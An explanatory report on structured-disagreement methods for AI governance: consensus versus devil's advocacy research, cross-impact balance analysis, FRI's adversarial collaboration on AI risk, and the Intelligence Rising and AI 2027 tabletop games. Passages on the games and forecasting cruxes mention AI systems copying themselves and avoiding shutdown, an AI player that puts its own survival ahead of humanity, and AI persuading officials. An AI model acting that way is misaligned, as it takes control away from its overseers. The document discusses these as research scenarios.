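In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus discussion in a laboratory experiment. Groups using either method produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decisions.

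In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) offer an explanation for the difference in quality. They compared each group's work with the average of what its members produced individually. Groups using either conflict method did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups did not. The consensus groups apparently failed to use some of their members' abilities, perhaps because a member with a better idea had less reason to argue for it.

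Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-advancing middle managers over time. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which business undergraduates and experienced managers ran companies in a computerised business game. Dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning than devil's advocacy or consensus. Participants liked it best, which contradicts the earlier finding on satisfaction, possibly because players soon see the results of their decisions, whereas people discussing a written case see only their colleagues' reactions.

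Researchers have had more trouble choosing between the two conflict methods. Cosier judged that several field studies favoured dialectical inquiry, though not conclusively, and that other findings suggested devil's advocacy might be better. In one of his own experiments, he found no significant difference between them overall. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, argued that the tasks had biased much of this research. In many of the experiments, people had to learn to predict a quantity from several imperfect clues, and the order in which they received the material may have affected the results. The experimenter also knows the right answer in such a task, which makes it very different from deciding whether to sign a treaty.

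Charles Schwenk pooled the studies in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989) to try to settle the dispute, and published a second meta-analysis in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), the second found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk conclude from past research that both methods work better than giving a group expert advice without built-in conflict.

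De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of working teams and found that teams with more disagreement about their task tended to perform worse. This is compatible with the earlier result. An organiser who assigns people to opposite sides lets them disagree for an afternoon, while a team that quarrels about its work every week may do so because the work is going badly, or its members may come to dislike one another. De Dreu and Weingart also cite an experiment in which teams made better decisions when their members had preferred different options beforehand, so disagreement need not be staged to be useful.

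The evidence for using some form of structured conflict instead of consensus is therefore fairly good for business problems, but much weaker for AI governance. The participants in these experiments had no chip factories or voters to protect, and an experimenter could score their plans for quality. A real official who has to defend the opposing plan may do it badly on purpose. Satisfaction also matters more when participants can walk out, because a treaty plan that scores well will still fail if half of them are unwilling to accept it.

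### Cross-impact balances

Two groups can base their plans on different beliefs about causes without noticing the difference. One government might negotiate seriously because it expects a fast AI take-off to frighten its rivals, while another expects one to make them race. A two-by-two grid can't represent this difference because it leaves the writers to judge whether each future is internally consistent.

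Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, replaces that judgement with a calculation. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* outlines the steps. Analysts list the main factors and the states that each can take, then score how strongly each state promotes or inhibits every other. The scores can come from published research, experts or the analysts' own estimates. To test a scenario, the analysts add up the scores that each state receives from the other factors' states in that scenario. The scenario is consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total.

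Researchers at the University of Stuttgart maintain cross-impact balance (CIB) analysis and its software, according to ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*. The calculation is easy enough to do by hand, but it has to be repeated for every possible scenario. In the tutorial *CIB Analysis*, an imaginary country called Somewhereland has 486 possible scenarios, of which 10 are consistent.

A smaller example shows what happens when the experts disagree. Take-off is gradual (G) or fast (F), states agree on a limit (A) or race (R), and companies are cautious (C) or hurry (H). That makes eight combinations. Two camps give the scores below, and every other score is zero.

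| If this is the case | It affects | Camp 1 | Camp 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States agree (A) | Companies | C +2, H −2 | C +2, H −2 |
| States race (R) | Companies | C −2, H +2 | C −2, H +2 |
| Companies are cautious (C) | Take-off | G +2, F −2 | G +2, F −2 |
| Companies hurry (H) | Take-off | G −2, F +2 | G −2, F +2 |
| Take-off is fast (F) | States | A +2, R −2 | A −2, R +2 |
| Take-off is gradual (G) | States | A −1, R +1 | A +1, R −1 |

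The camps agree about companies and disagree only about how governments react to the speed of take-off. Camp 1 thinks governments cooperate when they are frightened, while Camp 2 thinks they cooperate when they have time.

In camp 2's scores, the scenario G-A-C, in which take-off is gradual, states agree and companies are cautious, is consistent because each outcome is favoured over its alternative. The agreement gives caution +2 and hurry −2, caution gives a gradual take-off +2 and a fast one −2, and the gradual take-off gives agreement +1 and racing −1. F-R-H is also consistent, because a fast take-off keeps the states racing, the race keeps the companies hurrying, and their hurry keeps the take-off fast. The other six combinations are inconsistent.

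Camp 1 has no consistent scenarios. G-A-C fails because the gradual take-off gives agreement −1 and racing +1. F-R-H fails because the fast take-off gives agreement +2 and racing −2. The camp's judgements form a cycle in which a fast take-off frightens the states into an agreement, the agreement makes companies cautious, and their caution slows the take-off. The states then relax and start racing again, the companies hurry, and the take-off speeds up. The cycle passes through six of the eight combinations, each of which fails on only one factor. The other two, G-A-H and F-R-C, fail on all three.

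If an organiser averages the two camps' scores to be fair, camp 1's view disappears from the results, even though both camps have equal weight. With a fast take-off, agreement scores (+2 − 2)/2 = 0 and racing also scores 0. Both score 0 with a gradual take-off too. The other scores stay the same, so the consistent scenarios are G-A-C and F-R-H, the same ones camp 2 had. The averaged table also implies that the speed of take-off makes no difference to governments, which neither camp believes.

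The averaged result would mislead a government deciding what to do. If camp 2 is right, the main task is to reach G-A-C, since a successful agreement slows the take-off, which helps keep the agreement in place. If camp 1 is right, a successful agreement removes the fear that produced it, so its negotiators would want inspections and penalties that are hard to repeal once governments relax. The organiser can avoid this problem by running the calculation separately for each camp and publishing both results, along with the scores on which the camps differ.

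CIB finds no consistent scenarios for camp 1 because it looks for combinations that stay as they are, and camp 1 believes that things will keep changing. Camp 1 might still object that it does expect some future to happen. The cycle shouldn't be taken too literally, since companies can't make a take-off gradual after it has happened quickly. A model that divided the period into stages would suit this camp better. The result is also fragile, because G-A-C would pass on a tie if camp 1 decided that a gradual take-off has no effect on governments and changed the −1 and +1 to zeros. Experts can easily differ by one point on a question like this, so organisers should check which scores the result depends on before they publish it.

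### Adversarial collaboration on AI risk

None of these methods requires participants to give probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American nonprofit, asked for many probabilities in a project that brought together people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

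The project followed a 2022 FRI tournament in which experts estimated AI risk to be much higher than superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting competitions. Some readers thought the superforecasters hadn't properly encountered the arguments, and others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. FRI therefore recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI risk, most of them AI safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew the subject.

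The sceptics and the concerned participants worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

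The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
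| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Little of the small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six cited the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take the risks seriously. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not count as one, and one gave no reason.

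Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since participants could summarise the opposing arguments well. But the groups differed in more than their opinions. The sceptics were mostly professional generalist forecasters, while some of the concerned participants had been recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the study chose its 22 participants for their disagreement, it can't show how opinions are distributed among experts in general.

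#### How little the cruxes explained

The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this project meant questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. They and the staff came up with about 250. FRI turned 33 of these into forecasting questions for ten-minute answers, and four into questions that participants spent about an hour on.

One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

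The average change in the gap between two people's estimates is small for an arithmetical reason. Suppose a concerned person and a sceptic both think there is a 40% chance that METR finds the dangerous abilities. The concerned person's estimate of catastrophe is 25%, and would be 34% after such a finding and 19% without it. The sceptic's estimate is 1%, and would be 2.2% after the finding and 0.2% without it. These figures are coherent because 0.4 × 34 + 0.6 × 19 = 25 and 0.4 × 2.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 1. The gap starts at 24 points and becomes 31.8 with the finding and 18.8 without it, so the average gap is still 0.4 × 31.8 + 0.6 × 18.8 = 24 points.

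Any crux that both people consider equally likely scores zero for expected convergence, because each person's present estimate is already the average of what they would believe after the possible answers. The expected gap can shrink only if they disagree about how likely those answers are. The 5% figure therefore understates what a particular answer could do. In the example, a few years without dangerous abilities would close more than a fifth of the gap, yet the crux would score zero.

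The results are somewhat better, though still not encouraging, on FRI's other measure, which is how much an answer would change one person's mind. For at least half of each group, the best question was at least 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen. Concerned participants would change their minds mostly over progress in aligning AI systems with human goals, and sceptics over lethal new technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power. A successful alignment experiment might therefore reassure the concerned group without changing the sceptics' views.

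The groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. But when FRI asked for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The groups were much closer on the probability, over the next thousand years, of a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

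People who give very different probabilities can still agree on policy. One sceptic said that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. An organiser who had collected only the estimates would have placed this person on the wrong side of a debate about regulation.

#### Later work

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) still uses adversarial collaboration about AI, according to *About FRI*. The method's modest effect on beliefs is fairly typical. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects on various subjects. About 34% said that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of the last group had learned when their own theory worked and when their opponent's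 did, which is arguably more useful than a shift of a few percentage points.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments about AI risk from a popular podcast. The paper breaks each argument into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morality, and traces the dispute over existential risk mainly to causal premises, in particular whether designers can control how a complex system behaves. This fits FRI's finding that the two groups had different views of how the world works. Podcast guests choose what to discuss, though, and may leave out the interests an organiser most wants to identify.

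FRI has also checked the forecasts from its 2022 tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had been answered by mid-2025. Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, so neither group's record is yet a reason to trust its estimate for 2100 over the other's.

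## How games represent actors, choices and outcomes

Organisers can use a game to explore what happens when one government acts on its estimate and another responds, which a list of probabilities doesn't show. They must decide who gets a role, what moves the players can make and who works out the results. Any of these choices can favour one side of a dispute about AI before play begins.

### One turn of Intelligence Rising

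In its structured form, Intelligence Rising has four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the Chinese firm Tencent. Each team has scores for hard power (military strength), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. Each also has a stock of AI talent, which represents data and computing power as well as researchers.

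A turn takes about half an hour and represents two years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues and the player briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, describe the steps:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, at least one of which must be public. An action can be almost anything the players think of, from a new law to a naval blockade.
3. Each team assigns all its talent to basic research or to products and capabilities, in public or in secret.
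4. The facilitator, who runs the game, resolves every team's moves at the same time, rolling six-sided dice on which a 5 or a 6 is a success. The facilitator then adjusts the scores and tells the teams what has happened in the world.

Suppose the American and Chinese teams use their public actions to sign the treaty limiting training. In the same turn, Alphabet secretly puts its talent into a larger model, and China uses its second action to try to hack Alphabet. Every team commits to its actions before learning what the others chose. The facilitator rolls for the hack and for Alphabet's research, then privately tells each team what it has learned. If the hack succeeds, China learns that an American company is breaking the treaty. If it fails, the two governments may start the next turn believing the treaty works.

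Facilitators can also use an optional rule called a defection check. Each party to an agreement secretly tells the facilitator whether it will comply or cheat, and cheating is harder if the parties have put a lot of effort into verification. The facilitator judges how good the inspections are, though two experts on the treaty might well disagree about their quality.

The limit of two actions creates what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call an "attention economy". A team can't deal with everything, so it may have to choose between AI and the next election. This is a reasonable way to represent a president, whose time is limited, but a poorer way to represent a whole government, where one ministry can draft AI rules while another handles a trade dispute. The rule also gives Tencent as many actions as the United States.

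Research follows a technology tree, a chart on which each invention becomes available only after the ones before it. The version in use since 2020 has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. In the briefing's example, a general language model gives its developer one more point of talent. It also unlocks a product worth a point of budget and an automated propaganda system worth a point of soft power. The fourth and last level leads to radically transformative AI, whose effects would be on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Its two forms are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means a single goal-driven agent, and comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of specialised systems that together can do about as much.

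The tree commits players to some contested beliefs. Unlucky dice can delay an invention, but every invention on the tree works, so a player who expects the current approach to AI to stall soon can't turn out to be right. An early lead also tends to grow, because a new model can bring more talent. In an early version of the structured game, teams rolled one die for each point of talent on a project. If one success is enough for a breakthrough, a team with one die has a 33% chance, a team with three has 70% and a team with six has 91%.

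Simultaneous resolution is fair to the players, since nobody gains by waiting to see what the others do, but it is a less convincing model of how governments act. A real government that saw a fleet gathering around Taiwan would respond within days, whereas a team that didn't expect the blockade has to wait for the next two-year turn. The game therefore probably overstates the advantage of surprise.

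Some rules treat the two governments differently. Every second turn, a dice roll decides the American election, with adjustments for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. If the action and each extra check have a 60% chance of success, one extra check lowers the overall chance to 36% and two lower it to 22%. The designers have reasons for thinking that nationalisation is harder in the United States, but when Chinese teams nationalise companies more easily in the game, the result mostly reflects that assumption.

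### Winning, losing and the safety roll

The designers formalised the conditions for victory when they moved the game online in 2020. According to the briefing, a team wins if either of these things happens:

- One of its four powers is 3 points above the next highest and stays there for a full turn.
- It safely develops AGI or CAIS.

Everyone loses if either of these happens:

- Global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, falls to 0. Hostile acts between the United States and China lower it, as do harms from AI that nobody has dealt with.
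- Somebody develops AGI or CAIS without sufficient safety measures.

The four teams' interests are partly shared and partly opposed, as Parson says those of real parties usually are. The teams compete for a 3-point lead, but all of them want to avoid the collective losses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is another's loss, but this describes only the contest for the lead.

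A government that wants nobody to build radically transformative AI cannot win just by achieving that goal. Even if it gets a treaty to that effect and keeps everyone to it until the last turn, it wins only if it also has a 3-point lead in some kind of power. A conscientious player can ignore this requirement, because the briefing also tells players to act as their character would. But a player who is trying to win has a reason to race, so when a run (one playing of the game) ends in a race, the victory conditions may be part of the cause.

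A team that deploys radically transformative AI has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe. Teams can prepare by researching safety technologies, which are also on the technology tree. If several teams deploy on the final turn, each rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any of their systems is unsafe. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80% when one team deploys, 64% when two do (0.8 × 0.8), and 51% when three do. A third competitor adds a lot of risk under this rule even if it is as careful as the other two.

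People who work on AI safety could object to this arithmetic, which makes sense only if the teams' failures are independent. If all three relied on the same published safety method, it might work for all of them or for none, and the chance of a good ending would stay near 80%. The rule also excludes the possibility that safe systems could contain an unsafe one. A sceptic about AI risk would say that 80% is too low. Even when the teams have agreed to wait for very strong evidence of safety and nobody has cheated, the facilitators typically still roll a die, because they regard both the governance problem and the technical problem as unsolved.

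### From free play to written rules

For its first two years, the project that became Intelligence Rising let players choose their own roles and attempt any action they could think of. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes with the help of a random number. As a guide to how bold to be, Avin and colleagues told players that about one in ten of their actions should be something they thought the real actor had only a 10% chance of doing.

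In one of these games, held in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The scenario ended in 2035, with unemployment at 17.1% and a population mostly content because of a universal basic income. China was about to found a small city on Mars. Somebody had developed AGI, and sources put the chance that it was safe at between 25% and 75%.

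This run covers a lot, but it is very hard to learn anything by comparing it with another run. If a second group plays a weapons company, a health ministry and the UN, and its game ends in war, the difference might come from the roles, the players, the facilitator or luck. Avin and colleagues concede that this makes patterns hard to identify in the free games.

In late summer 2019 the designers spent five days in Oxford writing the first complete set of rules, which fixed the actors, their resources, the research options and the method for resolving actions. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge institute where much of the work took place, says in *Intelligence Rising* that the rules made sessions more consistent, allowed a wider range of people to participate fully and reduced the expertise facilitators needed.

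In exchange, the designers narrowed what a session could discover, because they built the structured game around questions they already found important, such as how relations between the United States and China affect which technologies get built. For example, if nobody plays an insurance company, the group can't find out that one would have been the decisive actor. Policy actions remained open-ended, though, and some players worked around the research system by inventing products and organisations that weren't in it.

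The game's first technology tree offered so many options that players picked at random, took the first one that seemed good enough or fixed on a distant goal. The designers later reduced the tree to two lanes, which made it easier to use but may also have made it less realistic. Avin and colleagues had suspected that the players' confusion might reflect a real difficulty, because AI that speeds up research could also overwhelm actual decision-makers with options.

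Results in free play depend on the facilitator's picture of the world. The structured game puts much of that picture into its rules, so it is still not objective, but critics can read the assumptions and object to them. For instance, the designers made the technology advance faster than their own median estimates, partly to make players take rapid progress seriously and partly to keep the world's politics recognisable to the end. They later found, to their discomfort, that the faster pace had been surprisingly accurate. CSER says openly that one purpose of the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible. That aim is legitimate for a training course but not for a neutral experiment.

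Games also remain difficult to compare. Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games whose core rules hardly changed, excluding games that used a "policy tree" introduced in 2023. But facilitators differed in how they decided whether a nationalisation succeeded and how safe an advanced system was, which are two of the most important rulings in the game.

### Giving the AI a player

In Intelligence Rising, teams own AI systems, whose character is unknown until the safety roll. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a separate player represents the AI systems. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists the other roles as the US government, China, the press and public, and a leading AI company, whose leadership and safety team are separate roles. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays the rest of the world.

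The Montréal session starts in January 2028, just after an American company has built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, so a session of three or four hours has at most eight turns and covers no more than two years. A session of Intelligence Rising often covers ten to fourteen years. Players of the AI Futures exercise can respond to a crisis within weeks, but they don't have time to train a generation of inspectors or wait for public opinion to change. A supporter of slow institution-building might reasonably object that the game begins after the important decisions have been made.

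Organisers can change the starting point or the character of a role to test an idea. In one variant, the Chinese government was competent and very worried about AI, and considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The scenario began about nine months before superintelligence, so even this unusually well-prepared government had little time to negotiate.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI at a table of about a dozen people. He first rolled dice for his character's values, because the organisers believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. The possible goals range from aligned to misaligned and include mixtures of the two. Adler got a mixture. His AI wasn't malicious, but it was to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted.

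Drawing the AI's goals at random lets people who expect alignment to be easy and people who expect it to fail play the same game and explore whichever case comes up. It also allows for intermediate cases that a single safety roll can't represent, such as an AI that is helpful until someone tries to switch it off. The same disagreement arises when organisers decide how likely each set of goals should be. If five of a die's six faces give a misaligned AI, most runs will be about misalignment, but their frequency won't be evidence of how common it would be in reality.

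No human can play a superintelligence. Adler points out that all his plans were probably worse than a real one's. The facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's actions succeed more often than the player's ideas deserve, but must then decide how much better a superintelligence would be at each task. This is especially awkward for persuasion. If the AI player makes a weak argument to the president, and the facilitator rules that a superintelligence would have made an irresistible one, the person playing the president has to act persuaded. One participant in a later run doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these games.

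#### How many AIs are there?

After one game, a critic argued that future AIs would get most of their goals from system prompts, the instructions a model receives before it starts work, and that training would mainly limit what they do. Companies run many copies of the same model with different system prompts. On the critic's view, a realistic game would therefore need thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals, and one AI player controlling a handful of factions would be a poor substitute.

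Someone familiar with the run replied that computing power was very unevenly distributed. The leading company's own AIs, which all had much the same prompt, made up about 20% of the world's AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions controlled around 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The smaller AIs could cause trouble and raise the alarm but had little power.

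This is a good defence of the game's internal logic, but the percentages describe an imaginary world, so they can't show that real AIs would form a few large blocs. Whether they would form blocs depends partly on who can use the best model. If only one company can use it, its copies could plausibly share a prompt, but once the public has access, each customer can write a different one. In this run, the public had access to the best models for a while, and the public's AIs did not affect the outcome much, though one participant thought they could have if governments had agreed on a pause.

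Both sides also rely on a guess about what makes copies of an AI act together. If training gives the copies a common goal that prompts barely affect, a million copies with different instructions could still act as one, and a single player is about right. If copies with the same prompt can work against each other, for instance because two departments give them conflicting tasks, half of the world's AIs wouldn't be a faction. Organisers could use one player for all the copies in some runs and several players who can't coordinate freely in others.

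### Who gets no seat

The designers of Intelligence Rising tested whether four teams were enough by trying out other roles in the free games, including militaries, health services, robotics and weapons companies, campaigners, academics and international bodies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that actors without the capacity for advanced AI research or direct authority over it had few moves and tended not to affect the outcome much.

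In reality, it may be true that only a few actors matter, since very few companies can afford to train the most advanced models and few governments can regulate those companies. But the experiment can't establish this, because the facilitator decided what each actor's moves achieved. If a facilitator believes that a trade union can't influence Alphabet, the union's strike will fail and the union won't matter in the game. The result also depends on which outcomes are counted, since an actor who can't affect who builds AGI first might still affect how many people lose their jobs in the process.

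The rule would have been risky even with perfect facilitators, since research capacity can move within the period a game covers. The designers chose Microsoft as a playable company mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last. They now acknowledge that small start-ups led the development of the most innovative AI. The game includes start-ups only as sudden events that the facilitator introduces, so no player has to think about what a start-up's founder wants. The designers also say they would have struggled to anticipate OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his attempt to raise trillions of dollars.

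Avin and colleagues also acknowledge that they concentrated on powerful people and left out marginalised points of view, although they note that designers in other fields have used role-play successfully to build empathy with such groups. In Intelligence Rising, people who lose their jobs or live under AI surveillance appear mainly as "concerns", a set of harms that teams can spend actions on, and as a fall in global stability. No player has to describe what these people experience or make demands on their behalf. The American team may still help them, but it will do so when stability is low or an election is near.

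Adding a seat for a group doesn't always capture the disagreements within it. The press and the public share a role in the AI Futures exercise, and in Adler's session one man represented the entire AI safety community. Members of the public disagree about AI, as do safety researchers, but a single player has to settle on one opinion. Roles that combine opposed positions are therefore especially problematic for organisers who want to study those positions. An early structured version of Intelligence Rising instead divided each team into two roles. Each government had a president and a defence chief, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. Players could then disagree within a team, and the designers saw alliances form between players in equivalent roles on different teams, such as the heads of the two laboratories.

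Other groups have designed games around actors that these two leave out, including a game about how AI would affect animal advocacy. It makes sense for the roles to depend on the question. A game about whether two governments can agree on a training limit probably doesn't need artists, but several people need to play the public if the question is whether it would tolerate the limit for ten years.

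### Who decides what happens

Adjudication is the procedure for deciding the results of players' actions. A short decision game can do without it, but if actions are meant to change the world for the next turn, someone or something must determine whether they work.

In most tabletop exercises, the facilitator decides the outcome of each move. A good facilitator can respond quickly to any move, so games with an open action space, where players are not limited to a fixed list of moves, usually depend on one. This gives the facilitator enormous power over the story. Rulings in Intelligence Rising may require knowledge of speculative AI research, corporate strategy and relations between great powers, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that making them in real time is difficult. The three facilitators in their study had also helped to design the game, and new ones came through their professional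 networks, so the people making the rulings have tended to think alike.

*Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020) compares several ways of deciding outcomes. Tom Mouat, a British army major who has run matrix games since 1988, sees some advantages in an umpire, who can keep results in line with research or steer the game towards a useful lesson when the players know little about the subject. But he warns that players may attribute the outcome to the umpire rather than to their own decisions, in which case the game loses much of its value.

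Even when a game uses dice, the outcome depends partly on the facilitator's judgment. In the AI Futures exercise, Reality rolls only when the outcome is uncertain. Two people who disagree about whether a treaty would survive a change of president may also disagree about whether its survival is uncertain enough to need a roll, and the facilitator has to decide this first. In other games, the facilitator chooses how many successes an action needs or, as with nationalisation, how many separate rolls.

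Organisers can also hand the decision to a separate panel, which wargamers call a white cell. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend this when players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity, even if they don't say so. For a game about AI, the panel could include one person who expects a fast take-off and one who expects a gradual one. They would sometimes disagree, and recording where they did would show readers which parts of the story depend on a disputed belief. A panel of technical experts is useful for narrower questions, such as whether a particular hack is possible. Mouat follows Armstrong in preferring role-play to experts for predicting how people will behave in a conflict.

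#### Matrix games

A matrix game gives much of this power to the players. The American designer Chris Engle invented the format, and the US Army War College, among others, has used it, according to *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a form that uses an actual matrix to help weigh the resources behind each action, but Mouat's version needs only words.

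The active player describes an action, its measurable result and why it would work. The other players can then argue that it wouldn't. If nobody has a good objection, the action usually succeeds without a roll. Otherwise, in the version hobby players commonly use, somebody rolls two six-sided dice and needs a total of 7 or more. Each strong argument in favour adds 1 to the total, and each strong argument against subtracts 1.

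An action with no arguments on either side succeeds if two dice add up to 7 or more, which has a 58% chance (21/36). One net argument in favour lowers the required total to 6 and raises the chance to 72% (26/36), while one net argument against raises the total to 8 and lowers the chance to 42% (15/36).

| Net arguments | Total needed on the dice | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Three in favour | 4 | 92% |
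| Two in favour | 5 | 83% |
| One in favour | 6 | 72% |
| None | 7 | 58% |
| One against | 8 | 42% |
| Two against | 9 | 28% |
| Three against | 10 | 17% |

Suppose the American team wants to take over Alphabet's AI laboratory. The team argues that a recent accident has frightened voters, and that the Defense Production Act already gives the president wide powers over companies. Alphabet replies that it would delay the takeover in court for years. With two arguments in favour and one against, the takeover has a 72% chance of success.

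The facilitator still has some influence, because they decide which arguments are strong. Mouat suggests that a compelling reason can count twice and that two or three weak ones might count as one, so that nobody wins by listing trivial points. If the facilitator counts the court case twice, the takeover has a 58% chance. If the facilitator also dismisses the accident as irrelevant, the chance falls to 42%, even though the players' arguments haven't changed. But unlike an umpire who simply announces that the takeover failed, this facilitator has to give reasons in front of people who can dispute them. If the dice go against the American team, the argument about the courts also provides an explanation.

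The starting chance of 58% favours whoever is trying to change something. Mouat defends this as a "narrative bias" that keeps the story moving, and he offers a different roll for people who prefer an even chance. The bias matters more in a game about AI than in a hobby game. If four teams each take two actions a turn, and the arguments for and against each action balance, nearly five of the eight actions will succeed on average. If most attempted cyberattacks, takeovers and treaties succeed, the imagined decade will be very eventful, and participants who expect most bold plans to fail will find it unrealistic.

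Turn order also matters in a matrix game, because players act one after another and later players must accept any action that has already succeeded. If the Chinese team succeeds in blockading Taiwan, the American team can try to break the blockade but can't argue that it never took place. Intelligence Rising avoids this advantage for early movers by having everyone commit to their moves at once. It also includes secret moves, which would be hard to resolve through open argument because a company can't discuss a hidden training run with its rivals without revealing it. Some of the most important moves in an AI race are likely to be secret, so a matrix game about AI would need a facilitator to settle them in private.

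Open argument favours people who argue well, which gives a confident official an advantage over a shy engineer who knows more. To limit this, an organiser can hold the discussion, then have every player estimate the chance of success and combine the estimates before rolling the dice. Mouat used to rely on the two-dice method but now thinks this one makes better use of a group's knowledge. It works best if the players have varied opinions and don't copy one another. If they already agree about AI, the combined estimate will be a precise number that reflects their shared view.

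The method for combining estimates also affects how much influence each player has. Suppose three of five players think the takeover of Alphabet has a 20% chance, a fourth says 40%, and the American player, who wants it to succeed, says 100%. The average is 40%, but the most common answer is 20%. If the American player had also said 20%, the average would have been 24%, so exaggerating raised it by 16 percentage points. Mouat prefers the most common answer because it is quicker to find, but it also gives a lone exaggerator less influence. He asks players to step back from their roles when they estimate, and concedes that this is hard for people who are absorbed in the story or badly want to win.

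All of these methods take time, and *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* warns that discussion among the players takes up everyone's time, not just the referee's. Eight policy actions at five minutes each would take 40 minutes, which is longer than a turn of Intelligence Rising. An organiser who wants the players to decide outcomes therefore needs fewer actions, fewer turns or a longer day. As a compromise, the facilitator can rule on routine moves and save discussion for the few actions on which the participants' real positions differ.

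Players can also challenge rulings afterwards. In the debriefing after the free games, Avin and colleagues revealed everything that had been secret and asked players to record any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. These disagreements give a reader some idea of which events were controversial, as long as the reader also knows who raised them. Mouat (2025) warns organisers to watch for players who think a game is good because they won or bad because they lost.

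## What the AI exercises found

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they were the first to publish results from a series of games about AI. Their 2025 study in *Futures* covers 43 runs of Intelligence Rising, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. RAND has reported on shorter exercises with very different rules, and a participant in two of the AI Futures Project's games has described how they went. A pattern that appears in more than one of these accounts is less likely to result from one designer's rules.

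### Who played Intelligence Rising

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38, usually with 8 to 12 players. Universities, student societies and training courses arranged half of these, think tanks or charities seven, AI companies four and insurance companies two. The list of client types doesn't include governments, although three games fall under "other". Half of the 43 games took place in Britain, and none of the in-person games were in China.

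The players knew more about AI than the general public. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

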